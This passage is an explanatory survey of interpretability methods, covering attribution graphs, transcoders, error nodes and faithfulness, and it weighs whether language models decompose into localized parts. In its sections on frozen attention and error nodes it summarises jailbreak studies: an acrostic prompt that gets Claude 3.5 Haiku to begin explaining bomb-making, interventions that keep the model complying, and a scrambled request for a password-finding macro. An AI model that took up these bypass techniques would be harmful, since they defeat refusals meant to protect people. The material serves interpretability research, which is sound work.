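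Reading one graph by hand can take an experienced researcher about two hours. The automatic method saves time, but researchers still have to make some choices. Birardi and Paulo tuned their thresholds on early examples and did not measure how much the groups would change with different thresholds. The sentences come from concepts in the original prompt, so the rules can find only the kinds of group that those concepts suggest. The program also builds new groups for each prompt, so to show that "Texas" is a stable abstract part, researchers would need to check whether the groups from different questions about Texas contain largely the same features.

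Using neurons doesn't avoid the problem either. Arora and colleagues report that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group them. Neurons exist independently of the explanation, but a group of neurons labelled "Texas" needs the same kind of justification as a group of features.

### Features that divide a continuous quantity

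Feature splitting raises the possibility that some features have no natural boundaries. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example in its study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the line so far ends at character 42. After a space, "tin" would end at character 46 and fit, but "aluminum" would end at 51 and belong on the next line. The model receives tokens without character counts, so it has to work out the length of the line itself.

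Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary related to the CLT, to find ten features that respond to the number of characters since the last line break. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen at higher counts, and for most counts two features are active at once.

The model's own representation is smoother than the ten features. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among these averages. The ten features correspond to points along the curve, and mixtures of two or three neighbouring features approximate the counts in between.

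The curve affects the model's predictions. When the researchers removed the six dimensions from an early layer, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting other tokens. They also replaced the part of the activity for a count of 42 characters with the average for another count, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. These tests identify the six-dimensional space as an abstract part whose subtask is to represent the character count.

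Each of the ten features is less clearly a part of the network. Nothing special happens at 35 or 55 characters in a line, and a dictionary with all its ranges shifted by five characters might describe the curve equally well, which would make the features arbitrary cuts through a continuous quantity. But Gurnee and colleagues found the same features in dictionaries of different sizes, although some features split according to line width. This is evidence against a purely arbitrary division, and they conclude that the features divide the curve in a standard way.

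The model's neurons may partly determine how features divide up the range of character counts. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight features with clear peaks at particular character counts, and seven of them each followed the response of a single neuron. But across all layers, only 27 of the 142 features that passed a looser test for a peak matched a neuron's weights, so the close match in layer 20 does not extend to character-count features in general.

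Several attention heads in Haiku compute the count together. Each contributes a rough estimate, and the curve appears only when the model adds their outputs. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The processing is therefore distributed over parallel pathways, even though the resulting count occupies a small, identifiable space.

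The choice between features and curves also affects how complicated the explanation is. To detect the end of a line, some attention heads compare the current character count with the line width. Described with features, this comparison involves many separate connections between features for different counts and features for different widths. If the count and width are described as curves instead, each head rotates one curve to line up with the other at a small offset, so it responds when only a few characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions as true but say that the feature description carries a "complexity tax". A graph could therefore show many interacting parts where a single operation on two quantities would explain the same behaviour.

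The features were still necessary for finding the curve. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to study line breaking without them and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the count along a straight line. Once they knew that the quantity was the number of characters, they could vary that number and trace the curve. Researchers have no comparable quantity to vary for most concepts, so it is much harder to tell whether features for Texas or a planned rhyme, for example, also divide a continuous structure.

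## Interactions that the graph holds fixed or leaves out

Complex localization requires stable parts that also affect one another only in limited ways. Otherwise, researchers cannot describe one part's subtask separately from the rest. Researchers fix or exclude several kinds of interaction before they draw an attribution graph. The interactions left in the graph look limited, because each feature only adds to or subtracts from the input of later features.

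### Frozen attention

Because circuit tracing freezes attention weights, the graph shows what information reached a feature but not why the model moved it there. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the graph "essentially useless" for some prompts.

One of their examples is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, features for the first "Sally" have direct edges to the output and to features that promote "Sally". The graph therefore traces the answer to the right word, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than to "visiting" or "sad". The likely reason is induction, in which attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed its earlier occurrence.

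Induction is well known, so a researcher could guess the missing step. The missing step is harder to guess in a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" connects it to the text of option B but omits the step in which the model picks out 1945 as correct.

Freezing attention can also change the result of an experiment. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, in which Haiku has to join the first letters of four words, which spell "bomb", and explain how to make one. Haiku begins to comply, then starts its next sentence with "However" and refuses. Features that are active at the start of a new sentence help to cause this switch. When the researchers set these features to zero with attention frozen, Haiku mostly skipped "However"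 and refused directly. When they let attention respond to the same change, Haiku went on complying. The features therefore help to determine whether Haiku refuses, though with attention frozen they seem to affect only the wording of the refusal.

This is the kind of modulation that Bechtel associates with integrated systems, because one group of features changes what information other features receive. The influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, unlike in the brain. Researchers still commonly freeze attention. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) holds attention patterns and normalization fixed when it traces circuits for how AI agents use memory.

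### Attention scores as products of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to cover the missing step. An attention head computes a score for each pair of a query position, which receives information, and a key position, which may supply it. The score is *x*ᵀ*Wz*, where *x* is the residual stream at the query position, *z* is the residual stream at the key position, and *W* is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head.

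Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to write *x* and *z* as sums of features, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (*u*ᵢᵀ *W* *v*ⱼ) + terms that involve a constant or an error.

Here *a*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the activation and direction of feature *i* at the query position, and *b*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are those of feature *j* at the key position. Each term in the double sum corresponds to a pair of features, so with 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for that pair of positions.

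A product can't be divided among its factors the way a sum can be divided among its terms. Suppose the query feature's activation is 2, the key feature's is 3, and the number in brackets is 0.5, so the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Removing either feature lowers the score by 3, and so does removing both, so the separate effects add up to 6, twice the joint effect. In a sequence of independent parts, each part contributes the same amount whatever the others are doing, but here neither feature contributes anything without the other.

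The next step adds another dependence. The head converts its scores into weights that sum to 1, using

weight of position *k* = exp(score of *k*) / Σₘ exp(score of *m*).

If two positions both have an attention score of 2, each gets a weight of 0.5. Raising one score to 3 changes the weights to about 0.73 and 0.27, so the head moves less information from the second position even though nothing there has changed. Kamath and colleagues explain the scores but not how positions compete for weight, and researchers still have to look by hand for features that matter because they draw attention away from a position.

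To connect the scores to a graph, they calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. For head *h*, the contribution is

*a*ₛ *a*ₜ (*v*ₜᵀ *O*ₕ *V*ₕ *v*ₛ) *α*ₕ,

where *s* and *t* are the source and target features, *O*ₕ and *V*ₕ are the matrices that determine what the head moves, and *α*ₕ is its attention weight between the two positions. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore built these graphs from autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. The price is that effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, which makes the edges more specific to the prompt.

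The researchers used this method to explain the second "Sally". The heads that carry it respond to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. An earlier set of heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt, through an interaction between features for first names and features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

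In the multiple-choice question, the important heads tend to attend to any text where "correct answer" features are active, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C. They could not fully trace how the model recognizes 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions.

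In the most informative case, Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow and answers "Yes". It answers "No" if the question says red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

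Defenders of complex localization can cite these heads against the claim that products rule it out. An electronic circuit can contain a component that produces an output only when it receives two signals at once, and engineers can still say what that component does. A head that compares two features can likewise have a subtask. The multiplication then takes place inside one part, and the computation is still a sequence of parts. On this view, the original graphs seem incomplete because they treat only features as parts, so they cannot represent one feature's effect on another's connection.

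The reply works less well when many heads share a task. For the "Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the others, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start doing so. If so, a later head's role in the experiment may differ from its role in the intact model.

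Further training can reduce the number of heads involved. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that after GPT-2 was trained to use sparse attention, 90% of the attribution came from 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Training can therefore make attention much easier to localize, but the retrained model is not evidence about how the original distributes computation across heads.

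### Features that stay inactive

Attribution graphs contain only active features, which makes them small enough to read. But a feature can also matter because something kept it from becoming active.

For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognize the name and apologized. In the graph, features for ordinary chat prompts directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, which therefore seem to be on by default whenever someone asks the model a question. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

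A graph that explains "Basketball" in the usual way omits this suppression. The inactive "can't answer" features have no nodes, so the negative edges that kept them inactive are missing too. Lindsey and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing the two prompts, looking at features active on at least one of them, and tracing what suppressed the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph, but they must first know which of millions to add. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

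The interventions mostly supported the account. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes led to answers such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse, and the other interventions worked only when they were strong relative to the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

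Suppression by itself is compatible with complex localization. One part can have the subtask of switching off another, and there is no feedback if the second part has no effect on the first. Gregory warned against concluding too quickly that a part of a radio is a suppressor because the radio hums without it. The known-answer features are real suppressors, and the evidence for this is better than in Gregory's example because it includes direct negative connections as well as experiments in both directions.

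Suppression makes it harder to tell whether parts act independently. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 3 by default and has a threshold of 1, and two other features each subtract 3. Removing either of them raises its input only to 0, so it stays off. Removing both raises its input to 3 and switches it on. In experiments that remove one feature at a time, neither would seem to matter. To detect such cases, researchers would have to remove features in combination and know to watch the inactive feature.

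### Weights that hold across prompts

An edge in an attribution graph describes one prompt, but part of it comes from a connection that is the same on every prompt. A feature can affect a later one at the same position without going through attention or any other feature. The strength of this connection is the context-independent virtual weight,

*V*ₛₜ = (Σⱼ *d*ₛⱼ)ᵀ *e*ₜ,

where the sum adds up what the source feature *s* writes at each layer before the target feature *t* reads. If a model's parts interact only in limited ways in general, and not just on a chosen prompt, these weights should show it.

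Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games in their 18-layer model. Many of the features these weights connected it to had no clear relation to games, probably because features in superposition have slightly overlapping directions and so interfere with each other. This interference can produce a large weight between two features that are never active together, and such a weight has no effect on what the model does on ordinary text.

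Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the effect by training a small network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then training a second network from a different random start. The weights that served the task were clearly positive in both networks, while the other weights were unrelated between the two, as expected if they came from accidental overlaps. They write that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying graphs of single prompts.

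Ameisen and colleagues tried to correct for interference by taking into account how often features are active together. Their measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

TWERAₛₜ = (E[*a*ₛ *a*ₜ] / E[*a*ₜ]) *V*ₛₜ,

where E is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the average activation of the source, counting tokens more heavily when the target is more active. If two features are never active together, the fraction is zero, and even a virtual weight of 2 disappears. If the fraction is 5, a virtual weight of only 0.1 becomes 0.5.

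The corrected list for the game feature made much more sense. Lindsey and colleagues also used TWERA to trace a general "harmful request" feature back to features for particular kinds of harm. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a similar product for components of a model's weight matrices. It multiplies how strongly two components are active together by how well one's output aligns with the other's input.

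Ameisen and colleagues found that TWERA, besides removing noise, turned many tiny virtual weights into strong connections, so the statistics of the text largely determined which connections counted. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the result therefore depends on the dataset. TWERA also handles suppression badly. If a known-entity feature always suppresses a "can't answer" feature, the two are never active together, and TWERA sets their connection to zero even though the suppression works every time. The measure also leaves out everything that passes through attention.

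A more direct test is to remove virtual weights and see whether the model gets worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this for a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They described the model, which has 2.9 million parameters, using about 331 million virtual weights that connect its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest weight from the token "IN" straight to the output promoted "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight had an effect, it made the prediction worse.

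Turner and colleagues ranked the virtual weights by how much they changed the model's output probabilities and removed the least effective first. Removing 70% of them raised the model's loss by about 0.01 nats, which is small compared with its training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Most virtual weights in this model therefore have very little effect on its behaviour, which supports the idea that dense weights make the parts seem to interact more than they do.

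The remaining 15% still comes to about 50 million weights. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights improved the model's predictions on average, many of them only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, would keep 90% of the total benefit. That is still more than the number of parameters in the original model. Interference explains much of the density, but many useful connections remain after researchers remove it.

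### Near-decomposability on one prompt

Graphs of single prompts look sparse, while virtual weights are dense. This could be because a language model is nearly decomposable relative to a context. On a particular prompt, most features are inactive, so most connections between features have no effect, and the few active features might form parts that hardly affect one another. On a different prompt, the model might divide into different parts.

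The first difficulty is that the edges are less sparse than the features. Ameisen and colleagues report that a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A graph with 300 nodes can have at most 44,850 edges, so 20,000 would be nearly half the maximum. The simple diagrams in published cases have few arrows because researchers grouped the features and left out much of the rest of the graph.

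A sparse graph also need not be nearly decomposable. Simon's condition requires strong interactions to fall mainly within blocks, and a long chain of strongly connected features can be sparse without dividing into separate blocks. Supernodes in attribution graphs are poor candidates for these blocks. Features that read at the same layer have no edges between them, so a supernode made only of such features has no internal interactions. Its strong edges connect it to other supernodes, which is the reverse of what Simon's condition requires.

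Whole pathways are better candidates. In Haiku's addition of 36 and 59, features within the ones-digit path depended strongly on one another, and suppressing them left the path for the approximate size mostly intact. This matches the pattern Simon described, at least until the two paths join. The pattern may also hold across a whole type of task, beyond a single prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues restricted the virtual weights to features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most of the connections made sense and linked the same types of features as the graph for 36 + 59 did.

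However, this evidence comes from experiments that held attention fixed. If the doors in Simon's building opened and closed in response to room temperature, a physicist who fixed them in place before measuring the flow of heat might overestimate how well the rooms are insulated. A fairer test would let attention respond and, as Wimsatt proposed, compare effects within each path with effects between paths. It would also use prompts that researchers had not used to define the paths.

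Even a good result would be narrower than what Simon had in mind. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A record of one run of a computer program can be a clean series of steps even if the program is tangled. Similarly, Haiku could be nearly decomposable on each addition problem while the full network is not. Researchers could localize subtasks within that context, but they could not assume that a feature performs the same subtask in other contexts.

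Different units might also reveal blocks in the full network. Turner and colleagues suggest that their model could be sparser if they described it by broader categories, such as languages or parts of speech, instead of individual tokens. Their result therefore counts against near-decomposability only in the units they used.

### Feedback through generated text

A single forward pass contains no feedback between layers, so feedback is not a reason to call the model an integrated system when it predicts one token. Over a whole answer, however, the text the model produces affects its later passes.

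The jailbreak shows how much this can matter. While Haiku spells out "BOMB", separate features promote the separate letters, and Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that the model had combined them into a word internally. The word existed as a unit only once Haiku had written it. Features for making a bomb became active a few tokens later, on Haiku's own phrase "To make a bomb". They activated features for harmful requests, which helped cause the refusal. The late layers had thus produced text that changed what the early layers did next, which changed the later output.

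An attribution graph for a single token takes the preceding text as given, but a series of graphs would cover more of the generation process. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into graphs of whole sentences.

Such a series would still have no loops, partly because researchers draw a separate node for a feature at each position. A biologist could likewise remove the loop from any metabolic cycle by drawing each turn separately, though the same enzymes would act in every turn. If a feature counts as the same part of the model at every position, then a feature in a late layer can affect one in an early layer through the text the model writes, and the model has feedback when it writes a whole answer.

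This feedback is unusually narrow because a late layer can influence an early layer only through the token the model outputs, which omits nearly everything else the late layer computed. Later passes can also access the internal states of earlier positions through attention, but only from earlier layers into later ones. The visual areas Bechtel describes, by contrast, exchange signals in both directions while they are still processing the same image. A model writing an answer is therefore an integrated system in Bechtel's sense, but its passes remain easy to tell apart. Researchers can study each pass as a sequence of steps, provided they also trace how the token it produces affects later passes.

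## Error nodes and the share of computation they stand for

Attribution graphs leave out attention scores and inactive features, but whatever the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) fails to reconstruct appears in the graph as error nodes. Researchers can measure what these nodes contribute to the output but can't say what they mean.

### Why an error node has effects but no causes

An error node represents the correction that the local replacement model adds at one layer and token position. These corrections give every layer the same input as in the original run, so the output matches the original model's exactly.

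A feature's encoder computes its activation from the residual stream, so researchers can divide its input among earlier nodes. They cannot do this for an error node, because an error is only the difference between two recorded outputs, and the transcoder contains no formula for it. As Ameisen and colleagues put it, error nodes "pop out of nowhere" in the graph. In the original model, MLP neurons produced the missing activity from what earlier layers had written, but tracing it would mean going back to the neurons, which the transcoder was meant to replace.

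A single error node combines everything the transcoder missed at one layer and position. It might contain a rare concept, small inaccuracies in fifty active features, and part of an unrelated computation. So although the node has a definite location, it does not correspond to a part of the model with a known function.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the influence measure from pruning, in which the inputs to each node add up to 1. Every path traced back from the output ends at a token or at an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from tokens:

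replacement = *I*(tokens) / (*I*(tokens) + *I*(errors)),

where *I* is total influence on the output. A path counts toward this score only if features alone connect the token to the output.

The completeness score gives partial credit. It takes the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, then averages these shares, with more weight for more influential nodes:

completeness = Σₜ *I*ₜ (1 − *e*ₜ) / Σₜ *I*ₜ.

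Here *I*ₜ is the influence of node *t* on the output, *e*ₜ is the share of node *t*'s input that comes from error nodes, and the sum runs over nodes that receive inputs. The output has an influence of 1.

In the invented graph, token E feeds feature F1, and F1 and the error node R both feed feature F2. F1, F2 and R all feed the output Y.

| Node | Influence on Y | Share of input from R | Influence × non-error share |
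|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| F2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| F1 | 0.7125 | 0 | 0.7125 |
| Total | 2.4625 | | 2.175 |

E reaches Y only through F1, so it has the same influence as F1, about 0.71. R has the other 0.29, and the replacement score is 0.71. Completeness is 2.175 / 2.4625, or about 0.88.

Completeness is higher because it divides the same influence from errors by the number of steps. It follows from the two definitions that

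1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / *L*,

where *L* is the average number of steps from a token or error node to the output, weighted by influence. In the invented graph *L* is 2.4625, the total in the table. If two graphs have the same completeness, the one with longer paths will have the lower replacement score.

This helps to explain an example that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, in which their 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The CLT's graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features score 0.78 and 0.37. The two designs lose a similar share of influence to errors at each step, but their replacement scores differ widely. Shi and colleagues suggest that shorter paths have fewer chances to pass through an error node. A rough calculation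 supports them. If 78% of the influence at each step came from tokens or features, a four-step path would avoid errors with probability 0.78⁴, or 0.37. At 80%, a two-step path would avoid them with probability 0.64.

The CLT's paths are shorter partly because it merges repeated features, which raises the replacement score even where the merging hides computation the model actually performs. Both scores also count any feature as explained, even if its label is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues think human interpretations are usually too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active, and they consider this another major source of error.

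### How much the graphs leave out

Error nodes can hide an entire computation of interest. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that finds passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, and Haiku refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal just before the answer begins, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so researchers can't trace how Haiku recognized the request as harmful. Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised by this, because the prompt is unlike the CLT's training text.

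Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for a quarter of prompts, which is the nearest thing to an overall success rate. They say this judgement is hard to quantify precisely, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the simplified diagrams of supernodes, because these often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem.

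Reconstruction error and the share of influence from error nodes measure different things. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, but 39% of the influence in the "telephone" graph starts at error nodes. The two can differ because errors at several layers contribute to one output, and an error's effect need not be proportional to its size. Shi and colleagues warn against treating unexplained activity, influence from errors and prompts with unsatisfying results as estimates of the same unexplained share of computation.

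The more recent *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports that a replacement model for Qwen-3 0.6B chose the same most likely token as the original 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for the 18-layer model's CLT. Little of this difference can be credited to progress in transcoders. The Qwen test used per-layer transcoders, with about 164,000 features in each layer, on prompts from a system that stores facts about a user. Each prompt ended partway through structured text, where the model had to supply, for example, one of four commands, whereas Ameisen and colleagues left out easy tokens. If the Qwen study held attention fixed in this test, as it did when tracing circuits, that would also have made agreement easier to reach.

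### What the residue might be

The residue, meaning whatever a transcoder fails to reconstruct, could have at least three sources, and each should behave differently as dictionaries grow.

| Source of the residue | Effect of a larger dictionary | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Parts not yet found | The residue shrinks toward zero | New features with recognizable roles take over the effects of error nodes |
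| Computation without sparse parts | The residue levels off above zero | Other kinds of sparse dictionary reach a similar floor |
| The dictionary itself | The residue depends more on design than on size | A different training method or different units remove it |

If parts are missing, an attribution graph is what philosophers of science call a mechanism sketch, an account that identifies some parts and operations but leaves gaps for others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that evidence about behaviour can suggest such sketches and limit what could fill their gaps. For the disguised request, researchers could vary the scrambling and record when Haiku stops refusing. The missing part must tolerate as much scrambling as Haiku does. An attribution graph is more informative than many sketches because each error node shows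 where a gap is and how large its effect is.

Larger dictionaries fill some gaps. Ameisen and colleagues found that both scores improved greatly as the number of features grew, though by diminishing amounts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues added features from a large sparse autoencoder to a smaller one. Adding the features that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary reduced its error by about 10%, so it had lacked information that more features could supply.

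The best evidence that some of the residue would remain comes from sparse autoencoders, not transcoders. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied open dictionaries of different sizes with about 60 active features per token. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 *n*^(−0.317),

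where *n* is the number of features. The formula gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. To reach 20%, a dictionary would need about 16 million features, and no size would bring it below 18.6%.

Gao and colleagues had earlier found a similar constant and proposed that model activity contains a component without sparse structure. As a control, they trained autoencoders on random Gaussian data, which has no sparse features. The exponents that Shi and colleagues report imply that doubling the dictionary reduced the shrinking part of the error by only about 3% on the random data, against 16% on activity from GPT-2. If a model's activity mixed the two kinds of data, larger dictionaries would explain the sparse part but make little progress on the rest.

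Engels and colleagues looked for such a division within the error. They fitted a linear map that predicts an autoencoder's error from the activity the autoencoder reconstructs. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. In the middle layers they studied, this predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the remainder stayed about the same size. They then trained new autoencoders on each part. The autoencoders trained on the remainder produced less interpretable features and left slightly more unexplained than those trained on the predictable part (59% against 54%). Engels and colleagues infer that the remainder contains fewer unlearned features.

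A permanent remainder would count against localization only if the model used it. Engels and colleagues found that leaving out either part of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to that part's size, so the model does use the remainder. Shi and colleagues also report that, in circuits Marks and colleagues built from sparse autoencoders, removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, but removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. CLT errors concern MLP outputs, so the residual-stream result may not apply to attribution graphs.

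The floor is less certain than the formula makes it look, because it lies beyond the dictionary sizes that anyone has measured and assumes a fixed number of active features. Engels and colleagues found a smaller remainder in dictionaries that allowed more features to be active at once. Some of the remainder may therefore be a product of the dictionary's design, consisting of parts that a strict limit on active features excludes. It could also be a computation that involves too many parts at once to be accurately called sparse. Improving the choice of active features after training reduced the remainder only slightly, while adding information from the features of earlier layers reduced it more. CLT features already write to later layers, so a CLT may avoid some of this error.

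Training data also affects reconstruction error. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained two autoencoders of the same size, with the same number of active features, on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. One was trained on activity averaged over a whole conversation turn, the other on activity at single tokens. The first reconstructed the turn averages with 9.7% error, the second with 35.5%. The error nodes in the disguised request may similarly reflect what the CLT was trained on. Researchers could test this by training a CLT on text that includes scrambled requests and checking whether features replace the error nodes.

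Changing the units can remove error nodes. The outputs of a layer's neurons add up exactly to its MLP output, so a graph that included every neuron would need no error nodes, though many of its units would be hard to label. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that a network need not have one true decomposition and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. On their view, some apparent failures come from the chosen scheme of explanation rather than from the network. Error nodes could be an example. But if every scheme with interpretable units left out something that affects the output, changing schemes would not solve the problem.

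The residue is probably a mixture of error that shrinks as dictionaries grow and error that depends on how researchers train them. It is not yet known whether CLTs have an error floor like the one fitted for autoencoders. Zhuo and colleagues found that the error of their CLTs for Qwen3-8B declined steadily, which neither establishes a floor nor rules one out.

### Why coverage does not settle how the parts are organized

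A replacement score of 0.61 is compatible with complex localization, because the missing 39% might consist of further parts that each do a separate job. It is also compatible with an integrated system in which the missing parts constantly adjust what the known ones do. Even with error nodes in the graph, the interventions on the Texas features are good evidence that those features help select a capital, but the interventions can't show that the identified path is the only one or the main one.

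Even nearly complete coverage would not show whether the computation is localized or distributed. In the Qwen-3 0.6B experiment, the model had to extract facts from a conversation, decide what to do with each stored fact, and answer questions from the store. For each task, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* compares the effect of removing the ten features that recurred most in its graphs with the effect of removing random active features from the same layers. The effects on the probability of the model's answer differed by 26 percentage points for deciding what to do with a fact, but by about one point or less for the other two tasks, too little to distinguish from zero.

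The transcoders reproduced almost all of the model's choices, but for two of the three tasks the researchers found no small group of features responsible. Many features may have shared the work, or attention, which the researchers held fixed, may have done it. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing 100 features instead of 10 raised the difference for extracting facts from 22 to 36 points, which suggests that many features shared that task.

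The invented graph shows why researchers can't use error nodes to distinguish complex localization from integration. Suppose R stands for a missing part that reads only from the token and performs a separate function. If a researcher removes F1 from the original model, R stays the same, F2 switches off and Y falls from 4.0 to 0.4, as before.

Now suppose R stands for neurons that adjust to F1 and triple their output when F1 is gone. F2 then receives 1.5 and stays on because this exceeds its threshold of 1.0. It contributes 2.25 to Y, and R contributes 1.2 directly, so Y falls only to 3.45. F1's importance depends on how the neurons behind R respond, and a researcher could not describe F1's role without accounting for them.

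Both versions produce the same attribution graph and the same scores, because R has the same value in the recorded run. The local replacement model treats every error as a constant, so it predicts 0.4 in both cases. Holding errors constant assumes that whatever the transcoder missed does not respond to changes in the features, and researchers can check that assumption only by intervening on the original model.

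## Whether the graph follows the model's own intermediate steps

Complex localization assigns subtasks to stages, and it is correct only if the system goes through those stages. A transcoder that matches the model's activity at every layer may still use different steps, just as two sorting algorithms can put a list in the same order in different ways. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) makes this comparison and traces the problem to the switch from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder only describes what a model represents, so a poor set of features makes the model harder to understand but doesn't misdescribe how it computes. A transcoder replaces a computation, so it can produce the right results through steps the model doesn't use.

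*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism, an animal that biologists study in place of another. On this view, an attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model until an intervention supports it.

### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

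This result is good evidence that the graphs identify which features influence which others. However, part of the agreement was easy to achieve, because direct effects between features follow almost automatically when attention is fixed. The comparison also used absolute values, so it did not test whether a feature raises or lowers its target.

In a more demanding test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the effects at later layers. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so the predicted effect was about the right size but pointed roughly 37 degrees away from the real one.

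The errors compound over later layers. The direction of the predicted effect gets gradually worse, while its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the errors in size, because it can't dampen a change as the original model's normalization does. They froze attention in both models, so the test does not cover errors that come from attention.

Larger dictionaries reconstructed the model's activity better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects of changes and much worse at predicting their size. Better reconstruction therefore does not guarantee better mechanistic faithfulness. Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities close to those of cross-layer transcoders, and errors in the largest per-layer transcoders grew slightly faster over several layers. At least in this test, writing across layers did not make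 transcoders less faithful overall.

### Shorter paths and a hidden loop

Merging repeated features makes CLT graphs easier to read by shortening their paths. It also removes the risk that one feature in a long chain of repetitions will be missing from the dictionary, which would stop researchers from tracing the chain any further back.

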